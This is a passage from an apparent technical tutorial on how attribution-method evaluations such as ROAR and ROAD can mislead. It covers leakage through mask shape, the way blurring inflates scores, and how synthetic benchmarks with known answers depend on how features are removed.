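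The second possibility can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose the lender's model approves high earners and ignores home ownership. Income agrees with home ownership in 80% of cases, so a model retrained without income can still reproduce 80% of the decisions. If the data also contain a copy of income, ROAR will make income look useless, as leave-one-out retraining did. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing many removal levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed. This works if the explanation ranks all the copies highly, but an explanation faithful to the model would give the unused copy a score of zero.

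The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical task in which a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out and leaves a patch in the same place. The new network can use the patch's position to answer correctly, so the explanation fails the test even though it correctly identified the object.

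Rong and colleagues checked whether this happens with ordinary photographs. They trained networks on masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, without any pixel values. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images. The same kind of leak allowed L2X's predictor to recognise digits from a single pixel.

### Blurring improves the score

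ROAR also seems to reward smooth attribution maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning approaches removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A missing beak is much harder to guess from the surrounding image than a single missing pixel.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrated the effect without any attribution method. They removed half of each bird photograph, either as random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed, although neither choice of pixels depended on the network.

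They then blurred real attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet a standard blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and a similar filter that spreads out the highest scores improved it in 74. Before blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82–95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

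A smooth map may still be better for finding which region of a photograph contains the information, because it removes a whole region. But according to Song and colleagues, a better ROAR score does not prove that a map reveals more about the network. They recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the score.

### ROAD as a cheaper test

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD, for RemOve And Debias, which makes the holes harder to see and skips the retraining. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

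pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12 + a little noise

If some of the neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves their equations together. It then runs the original network on the filled image, so it is a deletion test with a less obvious replacement.

They compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 by removing either the most important pixels first or the least important first. A consistent test should rank the methods similarly either way. With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the neighbour averages, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

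Retraining also made much less difference once the removed pixels were harder to detect. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and at 0.94 when the least important were. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR, so an analyst who wants ROAR's kind of comparison can reasonably start with ROAD.

But two rankings can agree and still be wrong, since both could share a bias. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, the standard blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. ROAD also has its own definition of a missing pixel, which it estimates from the pixels that remain. This is a rough form of conditional averaging, and it would fill a gap in the snow behind a husky with something like snow.

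Researchers still rely on these tests. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested their spectral integrated gradients method with insertion, deletion, ROAR and ROAD, and it did best on ROAR and ROAD. Its maps are less speckled than those of many competitors, so smoothness might explain part of the advantage.

They added a test that removes no features. It checks whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a hand-drawn box around the object, and their method did best on average at placing its highest score there. This avoids the missingness problem but assumes that the network uses the object to classify the image, so an accurate explanation of the network that recognises huskies by snow would fail the test.

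### Synthetic data with known answers

Another option is to create data for which the right attribution is known in advance. Hooker and colleagues did this to check ROAR. They generated 16 features from

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where z determines the label, η is a disturbance shared by all the features, and ε is separate noise for each. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain z. Hooker and colleagues counted those four as important and the other 12 as unimportant.

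Hooker et al. fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 unimportant features first. When they removed features without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were removed. They concluded that ROAR (remove and retrain) had correctly identified a bad ranking and that the ordinary deletion test, which doesn't retrain, had not.

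However, the fitted model probably did use the 12 features. They contain η, so the model can use them to subtract the disturbance from the other four. For example, if x1 = z + η and x2 = η, the model x1 − x2 recovers z exactly. x2 alone contains no information about z, but the model would be wrong without it. The early fall in accuracy may therefore have been an accurate finding about the model. It counted as a mistake only because the known answer was about which features contained the label's signal.

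Song and colleagues use a similar answer key in a counterexample to ROAR. The label is a coin flip, x1, and x2 is an unrelated coin flip. An attribution map marks x1 in half the cases and x2 in the rest, according to which one the model supposedly relies on. After the marked coin is removed, a retrained model can be right 75% of the time. A map that always marks x1 contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing x1 every time removes all information about the label and lowers accuracy to 50%.

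The other simulations in the literature also depend on what the researchers decided to call correct:

| Test | What counts as the right answer | What fixes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear models of Janzing and colleagues | Coefficient times distance from the average | Marginal averaging |
| Simulated tables of Olsen and Christensen | Shapley values computed from the true distribution | Conditional averaging |
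| Simulated drug response of Chen and colleagues | The 40 genes that caused the response | The causes in the data |
| Sixteen features of Hooker and colleagues | The four features that contain z | Information about the label |

In the same way, the census comparison took separately trained models as its standard, so retraining fixed the right answer there.

Even when we know the model and the data completely, we still have to choose how to remove features. We know the lender's formula and the exact share of each kind of applicant, yet income scores 8 with a baseline of zeros, 4.2 with marginal averaging and 3.3 with conditional averaging. We can use a simulation to show that an estimate of one of these scores is wrong, but not to decide which score to estimate.

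Synthetic tests are easiest to interpret where the different definitions of removing a feature agree. For example, we can add a column of random numbers that is unrelated to the other features and the label, and make sure the model ignores it. Its true score is zero whether we remove features with a baseline, marginal averaging, conditional averaging or ideal retraining, so any nonzero score is an error in the estimate.
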